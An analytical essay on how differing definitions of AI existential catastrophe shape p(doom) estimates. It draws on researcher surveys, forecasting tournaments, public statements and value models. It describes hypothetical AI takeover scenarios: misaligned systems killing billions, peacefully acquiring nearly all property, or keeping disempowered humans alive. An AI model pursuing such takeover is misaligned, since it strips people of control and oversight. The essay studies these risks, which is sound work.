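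Some futures are neither "good" nor "irreversibly messed up", the two categories the diagrams use. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* imagined an immortal human dictator who uses AI to rule for a thousand years, after which humanity has another chance at a good future. A forecaster who counts only permanent losses would exclude that dictatorship, even though people alive at the start wouldn't want to live under it.

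Christiano warned that his numbers have only "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. That variation is about as large as the effect of choosing between takeover and mass death as the definition. But on a more pessimistic day he would probably raise both estimates, so the ratio between them may be more stable than either estimate.

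One person who replied to Christiano put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90% and had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than 50%. After learning that it was 46%, this person concluded that the two disagreed less than it had seemed.

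## Do surveys and tournaments with different wording give different answers?

Christiano gave his figures for takeover, mass death and a ruined future at the same time, so they differ only in the outcome being estimated. Surveys are harder to compare because those with different wording were usually also given to different people in different years. The best evidence comes from surveys in which similar people were given several wordings, and from nearly identical questions put to very different people.

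### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences four times since 2016. The 2016 survey, with 352 respondents, asked about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave probabilities for five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome.

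This wording gives extinction only as an example, so respondents had to decide what else counts as extremely bad. One researcher might include a future in which humanity is comfortable but powerless, while another might rate that future as only bad on balance, or even good. The wording also doesn't distinguish between causes, so a war that people fight with obedient AI counts as well as an AI takeover.

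By 2022, when 738 researchers took part, the survey also included more direct questions about the outcome. One was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was how likely human inability to control advanced AI systems is to cause the same outcome. The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, added a version of the general question limited to the next 100 years. Each respondent saw only one of the three versions.

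| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet researchers' median estimate for it was higher, as it had been in 2022. Chance may explain some of this, because different people answered each version. People may also find a catastrophe easier to imagine, and so more believable, when the question specifies how it would happen. These results suggest that the funders' phrase "due to loss of control" may not lower estimates, though logically it should.

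Naming the cause doubles the median estimate but raises the mean by only a fifth. The median exaggerates the effect because people tend to answer with round numbers, so it can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their answers.

The question about "extremely bad" outcomes gave slightly lower results. In 2023, about 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% to 51% for the three versions in the table. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) summarises these results as a range of 38% to 51%. The difference is modest, considering that respondents had to make a judgement about value in one question, while the others described what happens to people.

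None of these questions asks about extinction alone, so the surveys can't show how researchers divide their probability between extinction and disempowerment. News reports have often ignored this. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 results were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The article criticised the survey as possibly biased towards alarm, but the headlines had also left out disempowerment, which the question included. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly presents the mean of 14.4% as a risk of extinction, although it also warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

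Respondents could also disagree about what "similarly" covers. If AI systems keep people comfortable but powerless forever, the disempowerment is permanent, but respondents may differ on whether it is as severe as extinction. Those who think it is less severe would leave this future out of their estimates, even though whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on whether it is compared with the stagnation baseline or the aligned-AI baseline.

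AI Impacts published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using responses from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and kept 1,580 of the 2,052 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

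The median had therefore doubled since 2023 with no change in the definition, so the rise must come from changes in opinion or in who responded. It too is smaller than the doubling suggests, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%.

The mean across the three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general question, so the other two versions must have averaged about 18%. Naming loss of control may have raised the answers and the 100-year limit may have lowered them, but together they made almost no difference to the mean.

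### The same question, different people

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the 16.2% mean among researchers in the 2023 survey. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers.

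The difference between the Harvard and AI Impacts groups is far larger than any difference between AI Impacts' own versions of the question. Wording may explain part of this, since the Harvard question added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. AI also advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys. But the most obvious explanation is that people who go to an event about existential risk from AI tend to be worried about it already.

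In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, though most of the respondents' concern was probably about AI.

Some respondents explained what they had counted. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if it still matched what humans would want on reflection, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now. These respondents were estimating different things in answer to the same question.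 Nobody can tell from the published numbers how much this matters, because the organisers didn't ask for a separate estimate of extinction.

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a public survey that asked about loss of control and the destruction of humanity separately. YouGov questioned 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. It found that 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. At least a tenth of the sample therefore thought loss of control was likely but the destruction of humanity wasn't. These figures are shares of people, not estimates of how probable each outcome is.

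Answers can also change a lot when the meaning of a question hardly changes. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to justify, and Portfolio reports that the team behind the survey doesn't know why it is so large. If phrasing can change a forecast this much, a difference of a few percentage points between two questions about extinction isn't good evidence that respondents were applying different definitions.

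Portfolio also mentions a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with a median of 10%, because someone can think AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation and still be more concerned about fake news.

### "Drastically less" valuable

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey went to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety. The median answer was about 20%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was about 30%.

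The same people answered both questions, so the difference between the medians isn't due to who was surveyed. The difference also makes sense, because AI systems might fail to do what people intended even after plenty of research, for instance if a company ignored the results.

Bensinger's wording sets a very demanding baseline because "than it could have been" compares the actual future with one that people might have achieved. It covers deaths, dystopias and great but stunted futures, and respondents don't have to say which they expect.

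But it gives no threshold, and commenters disagreed about whether losing 10% of the future's value would count. Such a loss is a small share of the total but enormous in absolute terms. A respondent who expects AI to go slightly wrong in most futures might put the risk at 80% if the threshold is a 10% loss, and at 20% if it is a 90% loss.

A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results* thought estimates should be especially high when the future is compared with its maximum potential, since people are unlikely to set things up perfectly. The commenter also recalled a similar survey in August 2020, in which they gave 65% to outcomes they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They answered honestly but felt uneasy about seeming weird. Other respondents may have lowered their estimates to avoid seeming weird, which would make the results too low under any definition.

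Bensinger's median of about 30% is three times the median AI researchers gave in 2024 for extinction or disempowerment. His broader definition of the outcome could explain some of that gap, but his respondents had also chosen to work on AI risk. Attendees of the 2026 summit, who were similarly selected, gave a median of 25% on wording close to that of AI Impacts. This suggests that who was surveyed explains more of the gap than the definition does.

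### Extinction and mass death in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds.

The tournament had separate questions about AI causing human extinction by 2100 and about AI causing a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000, so it could include a few survivors.

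| Median forecast to 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' median is four times as high for catastrophe (the death of a tenth of humanity) as for extinction, and the superforecasters' is nearly six times as high. The same people forecast both outcomes for the same date, so almost all of the difference comes from the change in outcome. The gap between the groups is even larger, with the experts' median about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and between five and six times for catastrophe.

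Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Among experts and superforecasters together, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction through AI ran from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. All the forecasters had the same definition of extinction, with a cut-off of 5,000 survivors.

If AI systems took power permanently without killing many people, that would count as neither outcome in the tournament. But an AI that killed 15% of humanity and then broke down would count as a catastrophe, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. The 12% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the experts' probability of existential catastrophe as Bostrom or Ord defines it.

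The format of the answer can matter more than the definition. In a follow-up survey for the tournament's report, members of the public put the chance of extinction through AI at a few per cent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events, their median was less than one in a million. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, so "2%" may have meant "unlikely". Superforecasters have much more practice, so their answers are probably less sensitive to the format.

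### Sceptics and concerned experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 for which the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours.

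They defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years. Collapse meant that, throughout that time, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, about a hundredth of its actual size in 2022, or the human population stayed below a million.

At the start, the sceptics' median was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end these had moved to 0.12% and 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and many participants said that the arguments weren't the reason for their updates anyway. This is strong evidence that definitions don't explain most of the disagreement about AI risk. The participants had one written definition and two months to clear up any misunderstanding, yet the concerned group's final figure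 was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. (The institute had recruited them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap isn't typical of forecasters in general.)

The groups also gave figures for broader outcomes.

| Outcome | Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | to 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years | to 2100 | 1% | 32% |
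| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being | next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The question about 60% of humans dying doesn't mention AI, so some of the sceptics' 1% estimate may come from pandemics or nuclear war. The two groups' estimates are closer on this broader outcome if measured by their ratio, which falls to 32, but further apart if measured by their difference, which grows from about 20 percentage points to 31.

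The two groups are much closer on the question about the next thousand years by either measure. This question has both a later deadline and a longer list of bad outcomes, so it is hard to separate the two effects, but the deadline probably matters more for the sceptics' answers. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would be better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If AI doesn't become the main force for another four centuries, few catastrophes that depend on its power can happen before 2100.

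The median sceptic seems to have thought it at least as likely as not that AI would displace humans as the main force by 2450. That comes close to permanent disempowerment, yet the median sceptic gave only a 30% chance of the bad outcomes on the list within a thousand years. The list leaves out a future in which people are numerous, content and powerless. Nobody asked the sceptics whether such a future would be a catastrophe, and on the aligned-AI baseline, counting it as one could have raised their estimate a great deal.

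The two groups also disagreed about whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The sceptics were more inclined to think it would. Someone who believes this will give a low probability of extinction even if they expect AI systems to take power, so a definition that requires extinction or near-extinction makes the two groups look further apart than a question about takeover might have.

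### A quarter of the catastrophe

Ryan Greenblatt commented that the institute's definition probably captured only around a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw little reason for the economy to collapse after a takeover and expected it to grow enormously. He also expected whoever was in power to keep some humans around.

In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill billions of people while taking over but leave many alive. The survivors get perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of all resources, still enough to support an extremely large population of digital people. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property and end up owning nearly everything, without having a reason to kill anyone. He also imagined AI systems that keep people alive for their own purposes, such as gloating over them. In each case, the population stays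 above a million and the economy above a trillion dollars, so the definition doesn't count it.

Greenblatt's figure of a quarter fits his later estimate that 25% of takeovers would lead to extinction. He also accepted that people might disagree about whether the peaceful scenarios are that bad, since everyone alive at the time could live a full life in reasonable comfort. He counted them because of what humanity would lose in the long run.

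If the definition covered only a quarter of the concerned group's expected catastrophes, as it did for Greenblatt, their 20% would imply a total of 80%, which they probably didn't believe. Their figure for extinction or collapse was more than half their figure for the death of 60% of humanity, so they seem to have expected fewer survivors than Greenblatt did. A member of the research team replied that the team's concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

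The researcher also explained that the team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether "unrecoverable dystopia" or the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential" had happened. They could at least imagine an observer measuring an economy or a population. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control were able to kill or torture humans easily. He added a second condition, that nobody had meant the systems as successors or that they had turned out badly misaligned, and he regretted that the test had to be so complicated. His test needs this condition to pick out loss of control to AI, because a government can also kill its citizens.

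### The institute's later panels

In 2025 the institute began regularly surveying a large panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. A dispute in the comments on *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel* (2025) shows that careless reporting can change a forecast's meaning. The institute had presented 23% as the probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matched reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to judge it rapid, could have given much the same answer. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the discrepancy.

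In late spring 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. The question is close to the tournament's from 2022 and has the same omissions. A Bloomberg article used the results to discuss whether AI will kill us all, and Insider.gr's Greek version has that question as its headline. Even if a catastrophe of this size were certain, that wouldn't answer the question, since nine-tenths of humanity might survive.

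Comparing the 2022 and 2026 results would also require allowing for changed expectations about AI. In 2023 the sceptical superforecasters tended to assume the world changes slowly. By spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

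### Public p(doom) figures

People who work on AI often summarise their views as a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. The table gives recent public statements with the outcome each person named. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes an estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, posted on X. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports what Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC. A Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, covers interviews with the researchers Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda. Scripps News spoke to Soares for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave his figure in a forum comment.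 Roman Yampolskiy's figure, which is older than most of the others, is in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within a decade | above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda | human extinction | not specified | at least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | human extinction | not specified | about 50% |
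| Nate Soares | everyone dies | not specified | the most likely outcome |
| Buck Shlegeris | AI takeover | within ten years | about 35% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | "doom" | not specified | 99.9% |

These statements can't be meaningfully averaged, because some are about extinction and others about takeover, and only some set a ten-year deadline. The people who made them are also not a representative sample. Irving and Nanda, for example, spoke to Palisade Research, a non-profit that found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

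News reports can also change the deadline or the outcome. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade" at more than 10%. Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which is clear from the article to mean by 2036. For someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s, those extra years could contain most of the risk.

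*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline is about extinction, but his words are about loss of control, and in 2023 he thought only half of takeovers would kill most people within ten years of powerful AI. He gave no number with the new statement, so it doesn't replace his earlier estimates, but it suggests he has become more worried about the near future.

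Hinton could believe both of his estimates at once, although they are similarly easy to misread as a large move towards optimism. His 10% from September 2026 covers only the death of all humans within the next ten years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists an older estimate of 50% from him, taken from Wikipedia. The list gives no deadline for that figure, and the outcome is unclear because the paper presents the list as estimates of human extinction, while the Wikipedia definition in its footnote covers "existentially catastrophic outcomes" in general.

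Shlegeris's 35% also looks far more pessimistic than Hubinger's "above 10%", but he mostly agrees with Greenblatt's estimates of deaths after a takeover. If a takeover has a 25% chance of leading to extinction:

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

This puts Shlegeris at about 9% on extinction, slightly below Hubinger. The periods differ, because Greenblatt counts extinction up to 300 years after a takeover, while Hubinger's figure covers only deaths within the decade.

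## Which definition should an estimate use?

Readers can compare Buck Shlegeris's estimate with Evan Hubinger's because Shlegeris specified AI takeover and Hubinger specified the death of all humans. If a forecaster gives a probability of "existential catastrophe" without defining it, readers can't adjust it to compare it with other estimates. A forecaster choosing a definition has to decide what the estimate is for, since an estimate that works well for warning the public may be a poor guide to which research to fund.

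### Extinction only

The extinction definition has the advantage that people already understand it. Although Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a definition based on expected value, they recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever it fits, because "existential risk" is jargon. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is the "most graspable form" of existential risk. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, keeps as far as possible to the "simpler question" of what could kill everyone and how likely that is.

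Extinction is also easier to check, at least when it hasn't happened, because anyone can see that humans still exist. There is no similar way to check whether a loss of power is permanent. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a society that hasn't recovered by a particular date might still recover later, so a forecaster who predicted permanent collapse could wait centuries without being proved right.

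Cremer and Kemp (2024) add a political argument in *Democratising Risk*. A definition based on lost value has to use somebody's values. They think the field has mostly used those of a small group who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, hope technology will turn humans into something better, and put the distant future first. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but think it is dangerous for so few people to decide which risks matter to everyone. They want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the questions of whether that would be bad and which kinds of society are good.

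The extinction definition leaves out permanent subjection. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence takes power, creates a nearly worthless future and conserves humans the way people conserve giant pandas. Cremer and Kemp's argument is a good reason to keep disputed theories of value out of a forecast, but a weaker reason to ignore the loss of self-government, which people with very different values would hate.

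Greaves says that people who study existential risk are at least as concerned about similarly bad outcomes other than extinction. She also notes that someone who doesn't think extinction would be terrible may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. An estimate that uses the extinction definition would measure the wrong risk for that person.

Surveys of the public only partly support the definition. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) found that people in the United States and China think preventing extinction deserves far more resources than it gets. But *The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, found that respondents generally didn't think extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover, unless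 extinction meant losing a utopian future. People may easily understand "extinction" and still not put the moral dividing line there.

An extinction estimate must also specify that it refers to living humans. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that people who aimed only to keep civilisation of human origin going would have no reason to work on AI alignment, since an AI that killed everyone would continue that civilisation.

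### The stagnation baseline

Under the stagnation baseline, "catastrophe" covers only futures that most people would recognise as terrible. Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years in which people live sustainably and fairly without much new technology. The second future can't be a catastrophe under the stagnation baseline, because it is the standard other futures have to meet.

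Common sense also seems to favour a modest standard. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and wonderfully happy, on an Earth restored to health. It says that, intuitively, no future could be good enough to justify giving this up for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of that better future. Refusing every such gamble implies that the common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best possible future. If value is proportional to the number of lives, the utopia has far less than that.

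One objection to a modest standard is that it may miss nearly all the value at stake. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that permanent stagnation is bad mainly because it keeps humanity on Earth, where it will die out much sooner than it would have in space, and only slightly because life before then would be worse. If so, stagnation is a kind of premature extinction, and the baseline for judging AI futures is already an almost total loss.

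One defence of the common-sense view is that value has a ceiling and a happy Earth is close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach. If a utopia around one star nearly reaches the ceiling, while the badness of hell grows in proportion to the number of stars it fills, a chance greater than one in 10<sup>22</sup> of hell around every star makes humanity's survival bad in expectation. This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up happiness and suffering on one scale, but not for someone who thinks a good life for everyone on Earth is enough and doesn't rank futures by their totals.

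The stagnation baseline compares a future with AGI to one without further technology, so it is most useful for deciding whether to build AGI. Someone who assumes AGI will be built and wants to know how much to spend on aligning it needs a different comparison.

### The aligned-AI baseline

The aligned-AI baseline compares the future if alignment succeeds with the future if it fails. If a project raises the chance of success by one percentage point, it gains a hundredth of the difference in value between the two futures. A future where humanity lives comfortably but the universe is wasted counts as a failure, which makes sense if the project could have prevented the waste.

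But this baseline is usually attractive because people assume that aligned AI would bring a superb future. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, doubts that humanity will achieve one just by avoiding disaster. He writes the expected value of the future as a product of two numbers:

V = S × F

S, or surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, or flourishing, is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the model formally and puts that best future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

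MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80% for S and 10% for F. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S to 100% would increase this to 10%, while raising F to 100% would increase it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large (72 percentage points rather than 2). Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the 20% risk of disaster.

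The ratio depends heavily on the inputs, as Forethought's other examples show:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

Preventing disaster may be worth even less than this suggests, because the worlds that need saving are probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is still 10% and the risk 20%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one (0.38 / 0.40). The expected value of F in the rescued world is only:

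0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

These ratios measure the size of each problem, not how much good the next dollar would do. Forethought guesses that flourishing gets 10 to 100 times less attention than survival but is 10 to 100 times harder to improve, so these two factors roughly cancel out. MacAskill calls this difficulty the strongest argument against his view and claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important.

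The model creates a problem for broad definitions of catastrophe. Take his 80% and 10%, and suppose that a tenth of the futures people survive into are worth 91% of the best feasible one while the rest are worth 1%. That split is invented, but it gives the right average:

0.10 × 91% + 0.90 × 1% = 10%

If a future counts as catastrophic when it has less than a tenth of the best feasible value, the probability of existential catastrophe is 92%. Only 20 percentage points of this come from what MacAskill calls failing to survive. The other 72 come from mediocre futures that people reach without such a disaster, and many of these may involve no loss of control over AI. The probability is also 92% if the threshold is one half, which is MacAskill's threshold for a "mostly-great" future.

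Forethought gets back to 20% by counting only futures within 0.1 percentage points of zero as catastrophes. The words "due to loss of control" in the funders' question exclude the mediocre futures without such a strict threshold. A forecaster could also measure losses against the future people would probably create with aligned AI, rather than the best feasible future. But if people who keep control would achieve only 10% of the possible value on average, alignment that only keeps them in control can't gain more than that 10%, unless losing control would be worse than nothing.

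Oddly, the strict threshold also implies that humanity technically "survives" into a universe full of suffering, because the value of that universe is far below zero, not close to it. MacAskill does put risks of astronomical suffering under flourishing. Forethought faces a similar problem with aliens. If an AI fills the universe with worthless structures and crowds out aliens who would have used the space well, humanity's effect on the universe is strongly negative, so this too would count as survival. Forethought doesn't accept that result and suggests setting the zero point at the AI takeover itself.

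### Is avoiding catastrophe the right aim?

The definition matters so much partly because of Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this rule with the example of a strong world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction through bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but also make civilisation 5% less valuable for ever.

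The essay divides the effect of any action into two parts:

(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The letter x stands for taking the action and b for not taking it. If the future without a world government is worth 100, the effect of forming one is:

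(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Someone who follows maxipok looks only at the gain of 1 and forms the government, although the future is worse overall.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post, replied that Bostrom had offered a rule of thumb, which can be useful or useless but not false. That seems fair to Bostrom. Bostrom also said the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between, and he thought many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time.

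*Beyond Existential Risk* questions this, because rival groups might divide up space. If some used their share well and others wasted theirs, the future could have anywhere from none to all of its possible value. A single probability of catastrophe would then leave out much of this variation, wherever the forecaster set the threshold.

### How the choice changes priorities

Suppose that, given AGI, there is a 20% chance that AI takes over. Everyone dies in 8% of cases, and people live on in powerless comfort in 12%. Either way, the AI wastes the rest of the universe. A funder can afford one of three projects:

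- Preventing deaths: in half of the takeovers that would have killed everyone, the AI now leaves people in powerless comfort.
- Keeping people in power: the chance of takeover falls from 20% to 17%, and the chance of extinction falls in proportion.
- Improving AI's values: in a quarter of takeovers of each kind, the AI treats people as it would have anyway but builds a civilisation with 40% of the value that aligned AI would have brought.

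The table gives the probability of catastrophe after each project, assuming that the aligned future is worth 100, stagnation and powerless comfort are each worth 1, and extinction with a wasted universe is worth 0. The threshold is a tenth of the baseline.

| What counts as a catastrophe | No project | Preventing deaths | Keeping people in power | Improving AI's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8% | 4% | 6.8% | 8% |
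| Much worse than stagnation | 8% | 4% | 6.8% | 6% |
| Any permanent disempowerment | 20% | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Much worse than aligned AI | 20% | 20% | 17% | 15% |

A funder who counts only extinction should prevent deaths. One who counts every permanent disempowerment should keep people in power, and one who uses the aligned-AI baseline should improve AI's values. They could agree completely about what each project would achieve and still choose differently. (The third project helps on the stagnation baseline only because a valuable AI civilisation passes that test even if it has killed everyone.)

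Forethought takes the third kind of project seriously and wants developers to choose values for AI that would lead to a good future even if alignment failed and the AI disempowered humanity. It concedes that almost nobody else cares whether an AI that kills everyone then does something worthwhile. Forethought would also like people who keep control to use it better, but succeeding at this wouldn't change any number in the table.

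### The wording of public documents

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, instead gives a definition of loss of control: a state in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

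The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause the outcome it describes, so it covers a deadly disease that terrorists designed with an obedient AI. The definition in the 2026 report specifies a loss of control but not what happens to people afterwards. The two funders asked about both the loss of control and the outcome, so neither document's wording could replace theirs.

"Extinction" was a sensible choice for a short public statement, because people can agree that it is worth preventing without sharing a theory of value. Someone who put the chance of AI takeover at 10% and the chance of extinction at 2.5% could honestly sign the statement, since 2.5% is still alarming. But readers can't tell from it whether the signatories mainly expect death or disempowerment.

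The broader wording in the 2026 report suits a review of the evidence, because experts disagree about what would follow a loss of control. However, "extremely costly" could describe either a very expensive cleanup or the end of human self-government, so the probability of loss of control in this sense is not the probability of existential catastrophe.

### Reporting each outcome separately

A forecaster can avoid choosing one definition by giving a probability for each outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts three outcomes as existential catastrophe: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. It says a single figure for extinction can be informative if the forecaster states the deadline, assumptions and evidence behind it. But separate figures let readers with different definitions use the ones they need. In the funder's example, readers would see an 8% chance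 of extinction and a 12% chance that humanity survives but is disempowered, instead of a "20% risk of existential catastrophe" that they couldn't interpret.

Separate figures also make it harder to forget slow routes to catastrophe. The paper divides the total risk in two:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E means that at least one of the three endpoints happens, C is a sudden or gradual civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding every endpoint if C happens. Suppose C has a 10% chance, Q is 70%, and people have a 6% chance of permanently losing their influence without any such catastrophe. The probability of E is then (10% × 30%) + 6% = 9%. A forecaster who considered only catastrophes and whether humanity would recover from them would leave out the 6% and estimate 3%.

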